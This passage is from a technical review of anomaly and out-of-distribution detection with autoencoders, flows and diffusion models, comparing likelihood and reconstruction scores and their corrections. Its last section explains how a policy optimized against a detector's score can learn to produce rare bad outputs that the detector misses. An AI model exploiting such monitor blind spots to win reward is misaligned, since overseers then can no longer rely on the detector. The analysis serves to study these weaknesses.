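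Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on all ten digits and tested it on abnormal images made from pieces of digits. When they blanked out the upper or lower half of a digit, the AUROC was 0.523. When they joined the top of one digit to the bottom of another, it was 0.761. Neither kind of image is an average of training images, so interpolation in the narrow sense doesn't explain the low errors. They conclude that the autoencoder seems to rebuild each part separately, without checking whether the parts belong together. The same ability helps it reconstruct unseen normal images, so it is hard to remove without making those reconstructions worse.

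### Anomalies in the training set

Extrapolation, interpolation and recombination can occur even when every training example is normal. If the training set contains anomalies, training directly lowers the error on them. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019) trained an autoencoder on images of digits, 95% of them zeros and 5% twos. At first the error fell much faster for the zeros. Later it fell faster for the twos, and after 10,000 passes through the data the errors were very similar.

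Their explanation is that the common class dominates the early updates because it has far more examples. Once the network reconstructs that class well, those examples produce only small gradients, and the few anomalies with large errors then determine the direction of training. Stopping early preserves a difference between the classes, but the network needed more than 4,000 passes to reconstruct the zeros accurately. A smaller network also reconstructs normal images less well, so the threshold has to be higher and more anomalies fall below it.

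### The disputed identity shortcut

Some researchers attribute the failure to an "identical shortcut", in which the network copies whatever it receives. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments with different types of network, each trained on normal examples of all 15 categories in MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial objects and surfaces. The networks reconstructed features that a pretrained image model had computed from the photographs. As training went on, the loss kept falling, but detection peaked and then became much worse. When the researchers trained a separate network of one of these types for each category, detection kept improving as the loss fell.

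They illustrate the shortcut with a one-layer network whose output is xW + b. If W is the identity matrix and b is zero, the network copies its input, which gives a perfect training loss and zero error on every anomaly. They argue that a network is more likely to learn this solution when there are many classes, because copying is easier than learning a complicated distribution. However, *Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024) reports that an ordinary autoencoder learns the shortcut on toy data with only one class. It attributes the shortcut to the model and treats interference between classes as a separate problem.

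Cai and colleagues reply that a small enough bottleneck rules out the shortcut. They consider the two linear layers around the bottleneck, which reduce D numbers to d and expand them again. Copying every input would require D² equations to hold with only 2Dd adjustable weights, and they conclude that this is impossible if d is less than D/2. Matrix rank gives a simpler and stronger argument, because a linear map through d numbers has rank at most d and so cannot be the identity on D numbers for any d below D.

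The one-layer example has no bottleneck, so the two arguments are compatible. *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (2022) also shows that an autoencoder without a bottleneck need not learn to copy every input. But an autoencoder that doesn't copy every input can still reconstruct some anomalies. PCA is not the identity when it drops a direction, yet it copies every point in the retained subspace. Cai and colleagues themselves observe that autoencoders with small codes still reconstruct some lesions. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, an autoencoder trained on digits failed to reconstruct a shirt but did reconstruct blank images and fragments of digits.

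The size of the code still matters a great deal, as the AUROC in three experiments shows:

| Numbers in the code | Digit 9 among other digits, Yoon and colleagues | Abnormal chest X-rays, Cai and colleagues | Brain tumours in MRI scans, Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.626 | 0.675 | 0.473 |
| 4 | 0.748 | 0.729 | 0.708 |
| 8 | 0.825 | 0.694 | 0.841 |
| 16 | 0.614 | 0.675 | 0.859 |
| 32 | 0.525 | 0.628 | 0.871 |
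| 128 | 0.546 | 0.605 | 0.865 |

Cai and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of the information the code holds. Ideally, the code would hold all the information in a normal image and none that is specific to the lesion. A code that is too large can also encode the lesion, while one that is too small loses normal content. The best size was 8 for the digits, 4 for the X-rays and 32 for the brain scans. A developer who has only normal data can't use the reconstruction loss to find the best size, because the loss tends to improve as the code grows.

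### An image that the detector rates as better than normal

Bouman and Heskes looked for anomalies that a convolutional autoencoder reconstructs well. They treated the digits 4, 5 and 7 as normal and trained the autoencoder with a two-number code, which is too small for the identity shortcut to explain any they found. The small code also let them search all of the relevant area of the code space. They laid a grid over that area, decoded each grid point into an image, passed the image through the autoencoder and recorded the error.

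The autoencoder has an area of very low reconstruction error near the code (−4.2, −5.2), away from the codes of the training digits. The image decoded from that point shares some strokes with the training digits but doesn't look like any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal training image was 8.47, about 600 times as high. No error threshold could flag this image without also flagging every digit in the training set.

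A second autoencoder, trained on the digits 0 and 1, had a tiny low-error area where the two groups of codes meet. The image decoded from that area was a blend of the two digits and had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for a normal image was 1.61. Another low-error area, at the edge of the codes for 1, decoded to a 1 drawn at an unusual slant, which a person would accept as normal, so low error away from the training data isn't always a mistake.

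Bouman and Heskes could easily find failures with some choices of digits and random starting weights but not with others. Some low-error areas also disappeared after one pass through the data and returned after the next. A user without labelled anomalies would have trouble knowing whether a particular network was affected.

The factor of 600 overstates the problem somewhat. Real handwriting contains details that two numbers can't hold, which raises its error, while the decoder's own images have no such details. A decoded image of an ordinary 7 might therefore also have a lower error than any real 7. The experiment proves that anomalies with almost no error exist, but it doesn't measure how often they would occur by chance.

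Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, later rebuilt the same autoencoder and used the other seven digits as anomalies. Its AUROC was 0.866, far from perfect but much better than chance. The same design can therefore detect anomalies from a data set fairly well and still give a nearly perfect score to an image found by searching for low error.

### The span of the normal groups

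Yamaç and colleagues offer a geometric account of why normal data with several groups cause trouble in two opposite ways. They approximate each group locally by a subspace, such as a line or a plane, and compare three sets: the union of these subspaces, which contains only the groups themselves; the "join", which is their span and so also contains all sums of their members; and the "meet", which contains only what all the groups share.

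Suppose that one normal group lies on the x-axis of a three-dimensional space and another lies on the y-axis. Their join (the span of both axes) is the xy-plane, and their meet (the intersection) is the origin. If the autoencoder's range grows to the join, the point (3, 3, 0) has zero reconstruction error even though it is 3 units away from either group. Yamaç and colleagues call this failure "join blindness". The autoencoder would still detect (0, 0, 3), which is outside the plane. If the range shrinks to the meet, the normal point (3, 0, 0) has an error of 3, and the detector may reject it.

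A linear autoencoder that rebuilds both groups can't avoid join blindness. If it returns (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0) unchanged, it must also return (3, 3, 0) unchanged, because a linear map's output for a sum is the sum of its outputs. In a toy experiment of this kind, Yamaç and colleagues measured an average error of 0.143 on normal points and 0.136 on anomalies within the span, with an AUROC of 0.456. A ReLU autoencoder with the same code size had errors of 0.244 and 1.624 and an AUROC of 1.0. Non-linear units make a tight fit possible, but the reconstruction loss doesn't require one, so Yamaç and colleagues, among others, have proposed training methods that shrink the learned range.

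Too little capacity causes the opposite failure. When data from M groups are pooled, a direction shared by all the groups keeps its full variance, but a direction specific to one group keeps only 1/M of its variance. With three groups, a specific direction therefore needs more than three times the variance of a shared one to be retained first. Yamaç and colleagues prove this for linear autoencoders under restrictive conditions, including that all groups have the same mean and that their specific directions are perpendicular to each other.

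The account also assumes that the autoencoder maps each input to the nearest point in its learned range. A real autoencoder may map the input to a point farther away, making its error larger than the input's distance from the range. Although Yamaç and colleagues regard extrapolation as another result of an overly broad range, their subspaces don't capture it well. In the diagonal example there is only one group, so the union, the join and the meet are all the same infinite line, which contains (100, 100). Even an autoencoder whose range matched the union exactly would therefore fail to flag that point.

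Their image results fit this account. With 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits, an 8 had a large reconstruction error and a 1 had a small error, which they interpret as the 1 lying within the span of the normal digits. The small error could also arise because a 1 has few inked pixels, so even a poor reconstruction of it can have a small squared error.

Yamaç and colleagues compared how well two models reconstructed sharp and strongly blurred photographs. A VAE's mean squared error was almost nine times lower on the blurred photographs than on the sharp ones, because it retained smooth content and lost fine detail. Its AUROC over seven blur settings was 0.133. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructed both kinds almost perfectly, and its AUROC was 0.568, close to chance.

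### How much of an anomaly survives denoising

Diffusion detectors typically add noise to a test image and then remove it with a model trained on normal images, which should replace any defect with normal content. The amount of noise, rather than a narrow code, limits how much of the original image reaches the model. Heavy noise hides a defect in a wooden surface but also hides the exact grain around it, while light noise leaves both in place.

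Zhang (2026), in *SurvAD*, worked out how a defect passes through this process. Let a be the strength of the defect in the current, partly denoised image, where 1 means fully present and 0 means gone. At each step the model predicts a clean image, in which the defect has strength k. A common type of sampler, which adds no fresh noise, moves only part of the way towards this prediction, so the defect's strength in the next image is

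a_next = q·a + (1 − q)·k

where q is the next noise level divided by the current one. If q is 0.5, a is 1 and k is 0.34, the next image contains the defect at strength 0.67. Even a perfect prediction, with k = 0, would leave half of the defect in the next image.

How much of a defect survives reconstruction depends on the retention k/a, the share of the defect that the model's prediction keeps. Zhang measured retention on DeCo-Diff, a detector that starts from a compressed version of the test image with no noise added, using 395 artificial defects pasted onto normal MVTec AD images. It rose from 0.34 at the highest noise level to 0.95 at the lowest. With many small steps, each halving of the noise would multiply the defect's strength by 0.63 at a retention of 0.34 and by 0.97 at a retention of 0.95, so the late steps remove very little of the defect.

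More of the defect also survives when the model takes more steps. In DeCo-Diff, the median share of an artificial defect that survived was 34% with one step, 58% with five and 61% with nine. For 1,220 real defects, it was 59% with one step and 79% with five. In GLAD, a detector whose training includes noised images of anomalies, only 20% to 23% of the artificial defects survived, regardless of the number of steps. Zhang attributes most of the increase in DeCo-Diff to the model's own predictions, which produce partly denoised images unlike those it trained on. The model retains more of the defect in such images. On an ideal path, the calculated share for five steps is 39% instead of 58%.

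Using fewer steps doesn't always help, because normal details follow the same equation. With one step instead of five, the model located defects better on metal grids but much worse on carpet and leather, where it smoothed away normal texture. Zhang tried ten changes to the sampling path or the training, and the best raised pixel-level average precision only from 76.8% to 78.7%.

A detector can still catch a defect when most of it survives reconstruction. With five steps, DeCo-Diff had an AUROC of 0.992 for telling defective images from normal ones, although 79% of a typical real defect survived. The 21% that was removed was usually enough to stand out, because the model retained a larger share of the normal detail than of the defects. The figures for real defects are less certain than those for artificial ones. No defect-free original of a scratched object exists, so Zhang had to compare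 each defective image with the most similar normal image.

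## Methods for correcting likelihood and reconstruction scores

Most corrections combine the raw score with a second quantity, such as the average score of normal data, the size of a compressed file or the likelihood under another model. Others change the training so that abnormal inputs get worse scores. Each correction relies on an assumption about the anomalies, and when that assumption is false, the correction can make detection worse even where the raw score worked well.

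### Testing whether a likelihood is typical

Since abnormal inputs can be too likely as well as too unlikely, a detector can flag both. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a test for a batch of M inputs. It compares their average negative log-likelihood with the model's entropy H and flags the batch if

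| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H | > ε

They estimate H by averaging over the training set, which worked markedly better than averaging over the model's own samples. They then draw many batches of size M from held-out normal data, compute the same difference for each, and set ε to the 99th percentile of those differences.

With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and 100% of batches of ten such images, while flagging about 1% of normal batches. With a Glow model trained on clothing images, it flagged 14% of pairs of digit images and 100% of batches of ten.

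Larger batches help because averaging reduces the random variation in log-likelihoods but leaves the gap between normal and abnormal inputs unchanged. If individual log-likelihoods have standard deviation s, the average of M independent inputs has standard deviation s/√M. Suppose that abnormal inputs have the same spread as normal ones but an average log-likelihood 1.6s higher. With normally distributed averages and 1% false alarms, the test would flag 16% of single abnormal inputs, 38% of pairs and 99% of batches of ten. This improvement requires all the inputs in a batch to come from the same abnormal source. If only one input in ten were abnormal, the test would flag about 2% of batches of ten.

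Testing data in batches doesn't help when abnormal data have the same average likelihood as normal data. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 images nearly the same distribution of likelihoods as new faces. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave a similar result for images of letters, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 images.

More recent tests use more information than the total likelihood. In a flow's internal space, the Gaussian log-density depends only on a point's distance from the centre. A point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 is at the typical distance, but no random draw would look like it. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, report that flows map abnormal inputs to points that are very unusual in ways the likelihood doesn't capture. They test how well the coordinates of a single input fit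 the expected noise. The coordinates should be independent, so one image provides thousands of draws and the test doesn't need a batch. They found no bias towards simple images in their experiments.

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, test batches, as the 2019 typicality test does, but use many likelihoods instead of one. A probabilistic circuit is a model that builds a joint distribution by adding and multiplying distributions over smaller groups of variables. The test computes the likelihood under each of many parts of the circuit, averages it over the batch and compares the averages with the values expected under the model. On tabular data and MNIST, it detected abnormal batches better than the typicality test. It can't distinguish two sources that have the same averages for every part, and so far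 it works only for discrete data.

### Comparing the likelihood with that of another model

A second group of corrections aims to remove the advantage of simple images. Serrà and colleagues compress each image with a general-purpose program and subtract the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the model's negative log-likelihood:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/D − L(x)

A high S indicates an anomaly. The compressed size corresponds to the negative log-likelihood under a very general model p₀, with p₀(x) = 2^(−D·L(x)), so S measures how much worse the trained model predicts the image than the general one. Both models assign a high likelihood to a plain grey image, so its advantage cancels. For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.950 for house numbers and from 0.024 to 1.000 for plain colours.

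These figures are somewhat optimistic because Serrà and colleagues compared each abnormal set with the model's training images. In the same comparison, new CIFAR-10 photographs had an AUROC of 0.618, although a perfect anomaly detector would not separate them from the training photographs.

Subtracting file size can also overcorrect. Complex anomalies have large files, so the subtraction removes some of the signal needed to detect them. Kamkari and colleagues tested the method on a flow trained on images of house numbers, a case where raw likelihood works well. The correction reduced the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.771 for detecting CIFAR-10 photographs and from 0.996 to 0.639 for detecting celebrity faces.

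The second model can also be a neural network. According to Serrà and colleagues, Ren and colleagues (2019) attributed the high likelihoods to background statistics, such as the number of black pixels around a digit. They trained a background model on randomly altered copies of the normal data and used the score

log p(x) − log p_background(x)

The background cancels only if both models capture it equally well, which depends on how much the developer alters the data and how strongly the background model is regularized. Results from later tests of likelihood ratios vary widely. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies, Kamkari and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.299, while Kim and Yoon measured 0.851.

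This sensitivity is to be expected, because a background model is a guess at the distribution q that anomalies come from. If q is known, the ratio p(x)/q(x) is the best possible score by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. The ratio therefore works to the extent that the guess is right. Using raw likelihood amounts to assuming that q is constant. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that raw likelihood is the optimal score if anomalies are spread uniformly over the input space, but images of house numbers are not spread that way.

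Likelihood regret, which Xiao, Yan and Amit proposed in 2020, uses a comparison model fitted to the test input itself. The detector adjusts the trained model to that one input and measures how much the log-likelihood improves:

log p_adjusted(x) − log p(x)

A normal input should gain little likelihood from the adjustment, because the original training already fitted the model to similar inputs. The adjustment has to be limited, since a flexible model could otherwise raise the likelihood of almost any input, and Kamkari and colleagues note that the method uses regularization. It requires a new optimization for every input, and it misses an anomaly whose likelihood is already close to the highest the adjustment can reach.

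### Adding a threshold on intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues accept an input as normal only if two conditions hold:

log p(x) > ψ_L and LID(x) > ψ_LID

LID(x) is the intrinsic dimension around x, and the ψs are thresholds. The second condition is meant to catch inputs in thin, high-density regions that hold almost no probability. For a flow, the estimate of LID(x) is the number of independent directions in which the map from the internal space to images stretches distances by more than a cutoff. The cutoff is chosen so that estimates on training images match those of a simpler PCA-based method, so setting it requires no anomalies.

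With a flow trained on clothing, the AUROC for digits rose from 0.073 to 0.951. With one trained on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.063 to 0.936 for house numbers, but only from 0.391 to 0.655 for celebrity faces. Diffusion models gave similar results.

The method never did worse than raw likelihood in this comparison, but the way Kamkari and colleagues measured performance guarantees that. With two thresholds, the possible combinations of detection and false-alarm rates form a region instead of a curve, and they report the area under the region's upper edge. If ψ_LID is so low that every input passes the dimension condition, only the likelihood condition is left, so the upper edge can't fall below the raw likelihood curve. A developer without labelled anomalies wouldn't know which pairs of thresholds lie on that edge. The method also misses any anomaly with both a high likelihood and a high intrinsic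 dimension.

### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon built a detector on the entropy account and on their finding that added noise lowers the likelihoods of house numbers. Let Q′ be the distribution of abnormal images after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They prove that

E_P[log p_θ(x)] − E_Q′[log p_θ(x)] ≥ (D/2)·log(e^(2H(Q)/D) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − D_KL(P ‖ P_θ)

The right-hand side increases with σ, so with enough noise the normal images P must have the higher average likelihood.

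The method, called SPEM, adds more noise to test images that are less similar to the training images, because the abnormal ones can't be identified in advance. A network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, converts the test image and all the training images into features. Let λ be the highest cosine similarity between the test image's features and those of any training image. SPEM adds noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α, where α is 0.4. An image with λ = 0.95 gets noise of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one with λ = 0.7 gets 0.12. The final score is the flow's likelihood for the noisy image.

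Kim and Yoon compared SPEM with earlier corrections on ten pairs of data sets, all with the same type of flow and one image at a time. The table gives the AUROC for three pairs, with the normal data first, and the average over all ten:

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, celebrity faces | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Average of ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.979 | 0.613 |
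| Compressed size subtracted | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.341 | 0.773 |
| Typicality | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.969 | 0.841 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.087 | 0.694 |
| SPEM | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Similarity λ alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.988 |

The three older corrections repair the best-known failure, but each falls below chance on at least one other pair. SPEM stays above 0.92 on all ten. But λ alone does at least as well as SPEM on nine of them, so the pretrained features could account for the whole improvement. In a variant called SPEM-noise, the flow receives pure noise instead of the image, and λ sets the strength of the noise. Its AUROC for house numbers was 0.994, even though the flow's input depended on the image only through λ. Kim and Yoon don't claim that SPEM outperforms similarity, and they conclude that entropy determines a flow's likelihoods more than content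 does.

They also tested SPEM with weak similarity estimates, drawing λ at random so that it separated normal images (house numbers) from abnormal ones with an AUROC of only about 0.76. SPEM's AUROC was between 0.785 and 0.819, which they present as evidence that the likelihood adds information. However, the raw likelihood had an AUROC of at least 0.995 on the same three pairs, so adding noise based on poor similarity estimates made a nearly perfect detector much worse.

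### Checking or restricting an autoencoder's code

Autoencoders can reconstruct points far from the normal data because nothing limits the codes that reach the decoder. A memory module, which Gong and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2019, stores a set of codes m_i learned from normal data. It replaces the code of each input with a weighted average of the stored ones,

ĥ = Σ w_i·m_i

where the weights are positive, add up to one and are largest for the most similar entries. In the earlier example with normal points on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), all stored codes are between 0 and 1. The decoder can then return at most (1, 1) for the input (100, 100), and the mean squared error is at least 9,801 instead of 0.

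A memory module prevents extrapolation more reliably than interpolation, because an average of stored codes from two normal groups can still lie in the gap between them. Bouman and Heskes add that the module makes normal reconstructions much worse and training more complicated. Yamaç and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10, treating each of the ten classes in turn as normal. The memory autoencoder's AUROC averaged 0.585, about the same as a VAE's 0.583.

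Another approach leaves the reconstruction alone and adds a penalty for unusual codes. Denouden and colleagues (2018) used the Mahalanobis distance d, where

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the normal codes. If the diagonal points are evenly spread, (100, 100) has a code about 345 standard deviations from the mean. The distance from a single mean fails, though, when the normal codes form two clusters, because a point halfway between them can be exactly at the mean. Zong and colleagues (2018) instead fitted a mixture of several Gaussians to the codes, in a model called DAGMM. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, its average AUROC was 0.544.

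Both versions assume that anomalies have unusual codes or large errors. An encoder discards information, so an abnormal input can have the same code as a normal one, and then only the reconstruction error can distinguish them. Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that distances and densities in the code space don't always detect anomalies. For example, the code for their blend of a 0 and a 1 lay between the two normal groups, where a distance from the mean could easily miss it.

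### Raising the reconstruction error outside the normal data

The normalized autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues gives reconstruction error the constraint that a likelihood has. It treats the error l(x) as an energy, a quantity that is low where the density is high, and defines

p(x) = exp(−l(x)/T) / Ω

where T is a constant and Ω makes the total probability equal one. Lowering the error everywhere would raise Ω and gain nothing. Training follows the gradient of the average negative log-likelihood,

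(E_data[∇l(x)] − E_model[∇l(x)]) / T

so each step lowers the error on training data and raises it on samples from the model itself. Those samples come from a search for low-error inputs, which starts from some image and repeatedly moves towards lower error with a little added noise. If the autoencoder reconstructs an anomaly well, the search should find it, and the next steps then raise its error.

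The method can correct only the low-error regions that its search finds. In a toy experiment, Yoon and colleagues used the common shortcut of starting short searches at training points. The searches never reached a separate low-error region farther away, so that region remained after training. The researchers now start the searches from decoder outputs, which tend to have low errors wherever they are.

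In the comparison by Kamkari and colleagues, a normalized autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.919 for house numbers and 0.887 for celebrity faces, well above the dual threshold's 0.655 for faces. It was the only method to exceed 0.88 on all eight pairs, and it needed no pretrained network or labelled anomalies. It generates lower-quality images, but this doesn't matter for detection. Because its reconstruction error and log-likelihood rank all inputs in the same order, the objections to density scores, including their dependence on the choice of coordinates, also apply to this error.

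Yamaç and colleagues raise the error on altered normal inputs instead, with a loss they call push and pull. Let x be a normal input, x′ = x + e an altered copy, δ the distance between them, and x̂ the autoencoder's output when it receives x′. Alongside the ordinary reconstruction loss, training minimizes

d(x̂, x) + max(0, αδ − d(x̂, x′))

The first term pulls the output towards the clean input, as in a denoising autoencoder. The second pushes it away from the altered input until the two are at least αδ apart. In the example where one normal group lies on the x-axis and the other on the y-axis, suppose α is 1 and the alteration moves x from (3, 0, 0) to (3, 3, 0). An autoencoder that copies its input then has a loss of 3 + 3 = 6, while one that returns (3, 0, 0) has a loss of 0.

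If the push term is at most a small value ε for an altered input, that input's reconstruction error is guaranteed to be at least αδ − ε. This guarantee is little more than the term's definition rearranged, and Yamaç and colleagues state that it is local to the alterations sampled in training. If those alterations moved points only along the z-axis, the guarantee would cover (3, 0, 3) but not (3, 3, 0), the anomaly that a linear autoencoder misses.

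For photographs with 16 kinds or levels of degradation, the average AUROC rose from 0.504 with an ordinary autoencoder to 0.929 with the loss. The results suggest that the loss can also help with alterations not included in training, such as rain and underwater images. The AUROC rose from 0.440 to 0.946 for rain and from 0.295 to 0.967 for underwater images.

The gains on objects and digits were much smaller. With 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits, the loss raised the AUROC from 0.893 to 0.897. The AUROC reached 0.929 only after Yamaç and colleagues added masking, a sparsity penalty and a second autoencoder trained on the codes of the first. On single CIFAR-10 classes, the loss gave an average AUROC of 0.713, against 0.696 for the best earlier method. For these experiments, they selected the final version of each network using validation data that included anomalies, which a developer with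 only normal data couldn't do.

### Training on known outliers

If a developer has examples of abnormal data, training can use them directly. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) called this outlier exposure. The outliers come from an auxiliary data set that stands in for the unknown anomalies. For a generative model, the extra loss can take the form

max(0, m + log p(x_out) − log p(x_normal))

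which is zero once the outlier's log-likelihood is at least m below that of the normal input. This supplies what the standard objective lacks, a direct penalty for high likelihoods on abnormal data.

The penalty covers only the outliers in the training set. Suppose that normal data follow a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0, that the known outliers follow one with mean 4, and that both have variance 1. The best possible classifier for these two sources ranks inputs by

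log p(x) − log q(x) = 8 − 4x

At x = 4 the score is −8, so the classifier correctly rejects a typical outlier. At x = −10 the score is 48, far above the score of 8 at the centre of the normal data. The classifier is therefore more confident that a point ten standard deviations from the mean is normal than that the mean itself is, whereas raw likelihood would have flagged the distant point. Keeping the likelihood and adding the outlier penalty avoids this error, but the penalty still contains no information about x = −10.

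*Machine Learning*, a 2025 review, concludes that the success of such methods depends on whether the assumed outliers realistically represent the actual ones. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that methods that create their own outliers by altering normal images fail on certain data sets. The rain and underwater results show that artificial outliers can generalize to new kinds of damage. However, damage changes a scene's texture while leaving the scene in place, and those results don't cover anomalies that look like ordinary photographs of the wrong subject.

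### Why every score has a blind spot

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no correction works against all possible anomalies. For any score, even one that uses perfect knowledge of the normal distribution P, there is an abnormal distribution on which it does no better than random guessing.

The proof constructs such a distribution for any score φ. To generate an abnormal input, it first draws a value t from the distribution of φ(x) under P, the distribution of normal data. It then chooses an input from all those with φ(x) = t, but with different probabilities from those under P. The resulting distribution Q differs from P, but the scores have the same distribution under both. Any threshold therefore flags the same share of normal and abnormal inputs, and the AUROC is 0.5. The construction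 needs only that, for a non-negligible share of score values, more than one input has the same score. This is almost always true when the inputs are images and the score is a single number.

Raw likelihood can fail even for a two-dimensional Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, where the density at a point depends only on its distance from the centre. Suppose a second distribution, Q, has the same distribution of distances but places every point on the right half of the horizontal axis. A plot of a few dozen points would make the difference obvious, but their likelihoods have exactly the same distribution as those of points drawn from the Gaussian. The 2019 typicality test uses only those likelihoods, so it would also fail at any batch size. A score based on direction would detect Q but would have its own blind spot.

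The theorem proves that each score misses some possible anomalies, but it doesn't show that realistic anomalies are among them, so it doesn't imply that all scores are equally useful. A single assumption can be enough to make the theorem inapplicable. For example, Zhang and colleagues assume that anomalies never occur where normal data can, and under that assumption a perfect density model detects all of them.

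Zhang and colleagues prove that if normal and anomalous data overlap, no method can separate them perfectly, and a wrong model can detect anomalies better than a perfect one. A model with density proportional to p(x)/q(x) describes normal data poorly, but it ranks inputs in the best possible order for detecting samples from q. A higher AUROC on a benchmark is therefore not evidence that a correction has improved the model of normal data, because the correction may only suit the benchmark's anomalies. Kamkari and colleagues suspect this of the compressed-size and background-model corrections, which they say "overfit" to the well-known failures.

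### Which corrections hold up in recent comparisons

In comparisons on images since 2024, methods that use pretrained features or reshape the reconstruction error during training have done better. Typicality tests remain in use as baselines. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) includes one for recordings of brain activity, along with density-of-states estimation. This method treats several statistics of a flow, such as its likelihood and volume term, as a point and checks whether normal data often produce similar points. Kim and Yoon tested a related combination. Its AUROC averaged 0.859 over their ten pairs, slightly above typicality alone, but was 0.405 for celebrity faces under a CIFAR-10 model.

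On tables of measurements, where raw likelihood already works well, there may be little to correct. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, compared 45 methods on 47 tables. They train a network f on normal rows to output the negative of its input z, and score new rows by

|f(z, t) + z|

where t is a number that varies in training and is fixed in testing. Since −f is then a reconstruction of z, the score is a reconstruction error, and the method has no need for a narrow code. Although such a network could in principle copy every input, the method ranked first on average for AUROC and for average precision. The theoretical possibility of copying therefore says little about how a particular network will behave on a particular kind of data.

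| Method | Cause addressed | Assumption | Remaining blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality test | Abnormally high likelihoods | Anomalies have an unusual average likelihood | Anomalies with ordinary likelihoods; mixed batches |
| Subtracting compressed size | Advantage of simple images | The compressor predicts anomalies relatively well | Some complex anomalies |
| Background model | Shared background statistics | Both models fit the background equally well | Anomalies unlike the background model's data |
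| Likelihood regret | Differences in likelihood between easy and hard inputs | Normal inputs gain little from adjustment | Anomalies that also gain little |
| Likelihood and intrinsic dimension | Thin regions of high density | Likely anomalies have a low dimension | Likely anomalies with a high dimension |
| SPEM | Low entropy of abnormal images | Pretrained features separate the two kinds | Anomalies with features close to normal ones |
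| Memory module | Unlimited codes | Mixtures of stored codes decode to normal data | Anomalies between normal groups |
| Distance or density of codes | Low error far from normal codes | Anomalies have unusual codes or large errors | Anomalies with ordinary codes and small errors |
| Normalized autoencoder | No penalty for low error elsewhere | The search reaches every low-error region | Regions that the search misses |
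| Push and pull | A learned range that is too broad | Sampled alterations resemble real anomalies | Anomalies far from the sampled alterations |
| Outlier exposure | No abnormal data in training | Known outliers resemble future ones | New kinds of anomaly |

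## What happens when outputs are optimized for high likelihood or low reconstruction error

Researchers usually test an anomaly detector on abnormal inputs from a fixed source, such as a set of house-number photographs, and measure how often it catches them. Optimization instead searches all possible outputs for those with the best scores. A detector that rarely fails in the test can therefore fail on nearly every output the search returns.

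Let s be an anomaly score, τ its threshold, Q a source of bad inputs and B the set of all possible bad inputs. The average-case failure rate is the probability that a random bad input passes:

P_Q[s(y) ≤ τ]

A worst-case failure exists if any y in B has s(y) ≤ τ, however rare that y is. AUROC is an average over random pairs of normal and abnormal inputs, so it measures only average-case performance.

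Suppose that one in a million of a reference model's responses is bad but has a normal score s(y), and that the detector catches every other bad response. A test on 10,000 random responses would have a 99% chance of including none of the missed ones. But if the missed responses earn a high reward r(y), a policy trained to maximize r(y) − λ·s(y) can improve its objective by producing them. Raising their share from one in a million to almost 100% requires a KL divergence from the reference model of about log(10⁶), or 13.8 nats. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, a reward advantage of 1.4 would be enough to offset the penalty.

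Bouman and Heskes's digit autoencoder detects unfamiliar digits fairly well, but a search found a non-digit that it reconstructs almost perfectly.

### Images with the highest likelihood

A diffusion model almost never generates its own most likely images. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for them by changing the way the model removes noise. One common sampler follows the equation

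dx = [f(t)·x − g²(t)·∇log p_t(x)] dt + g(t) dW

from high noise to low. The functions f and g come from the noise schedule, ∇log p_t(x) is the direction in which the log-density of noisy images rises fastest, and dW is a small amount of fresh random noise. Karczewski and colleagues run an ordinary sampler down to a chosen noise level and then drop the last term, so that the image follows only the deterministic part.

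If the data were Gaussian, this procedure would end almost exactly at the most probable clean image given the partly noised one. For real images it is only an approximation. The exact version would need at least 6,000 times as much computation per step for CIFAR-10, and it works only if the most probable image changes smoothly as the noise falls. Even with the approximation, at each noise level tested on CIFAR-10, none of 512 ordinary samples from the same partly noised image had a higher likelihood than the image the procedure found.

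The table gives average bits per dimension for ordinary samples and for the search setting with the highest likelihood:

| Training images | Ordinary samples | High-density samples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.17 | 0.24 | 3.93 |
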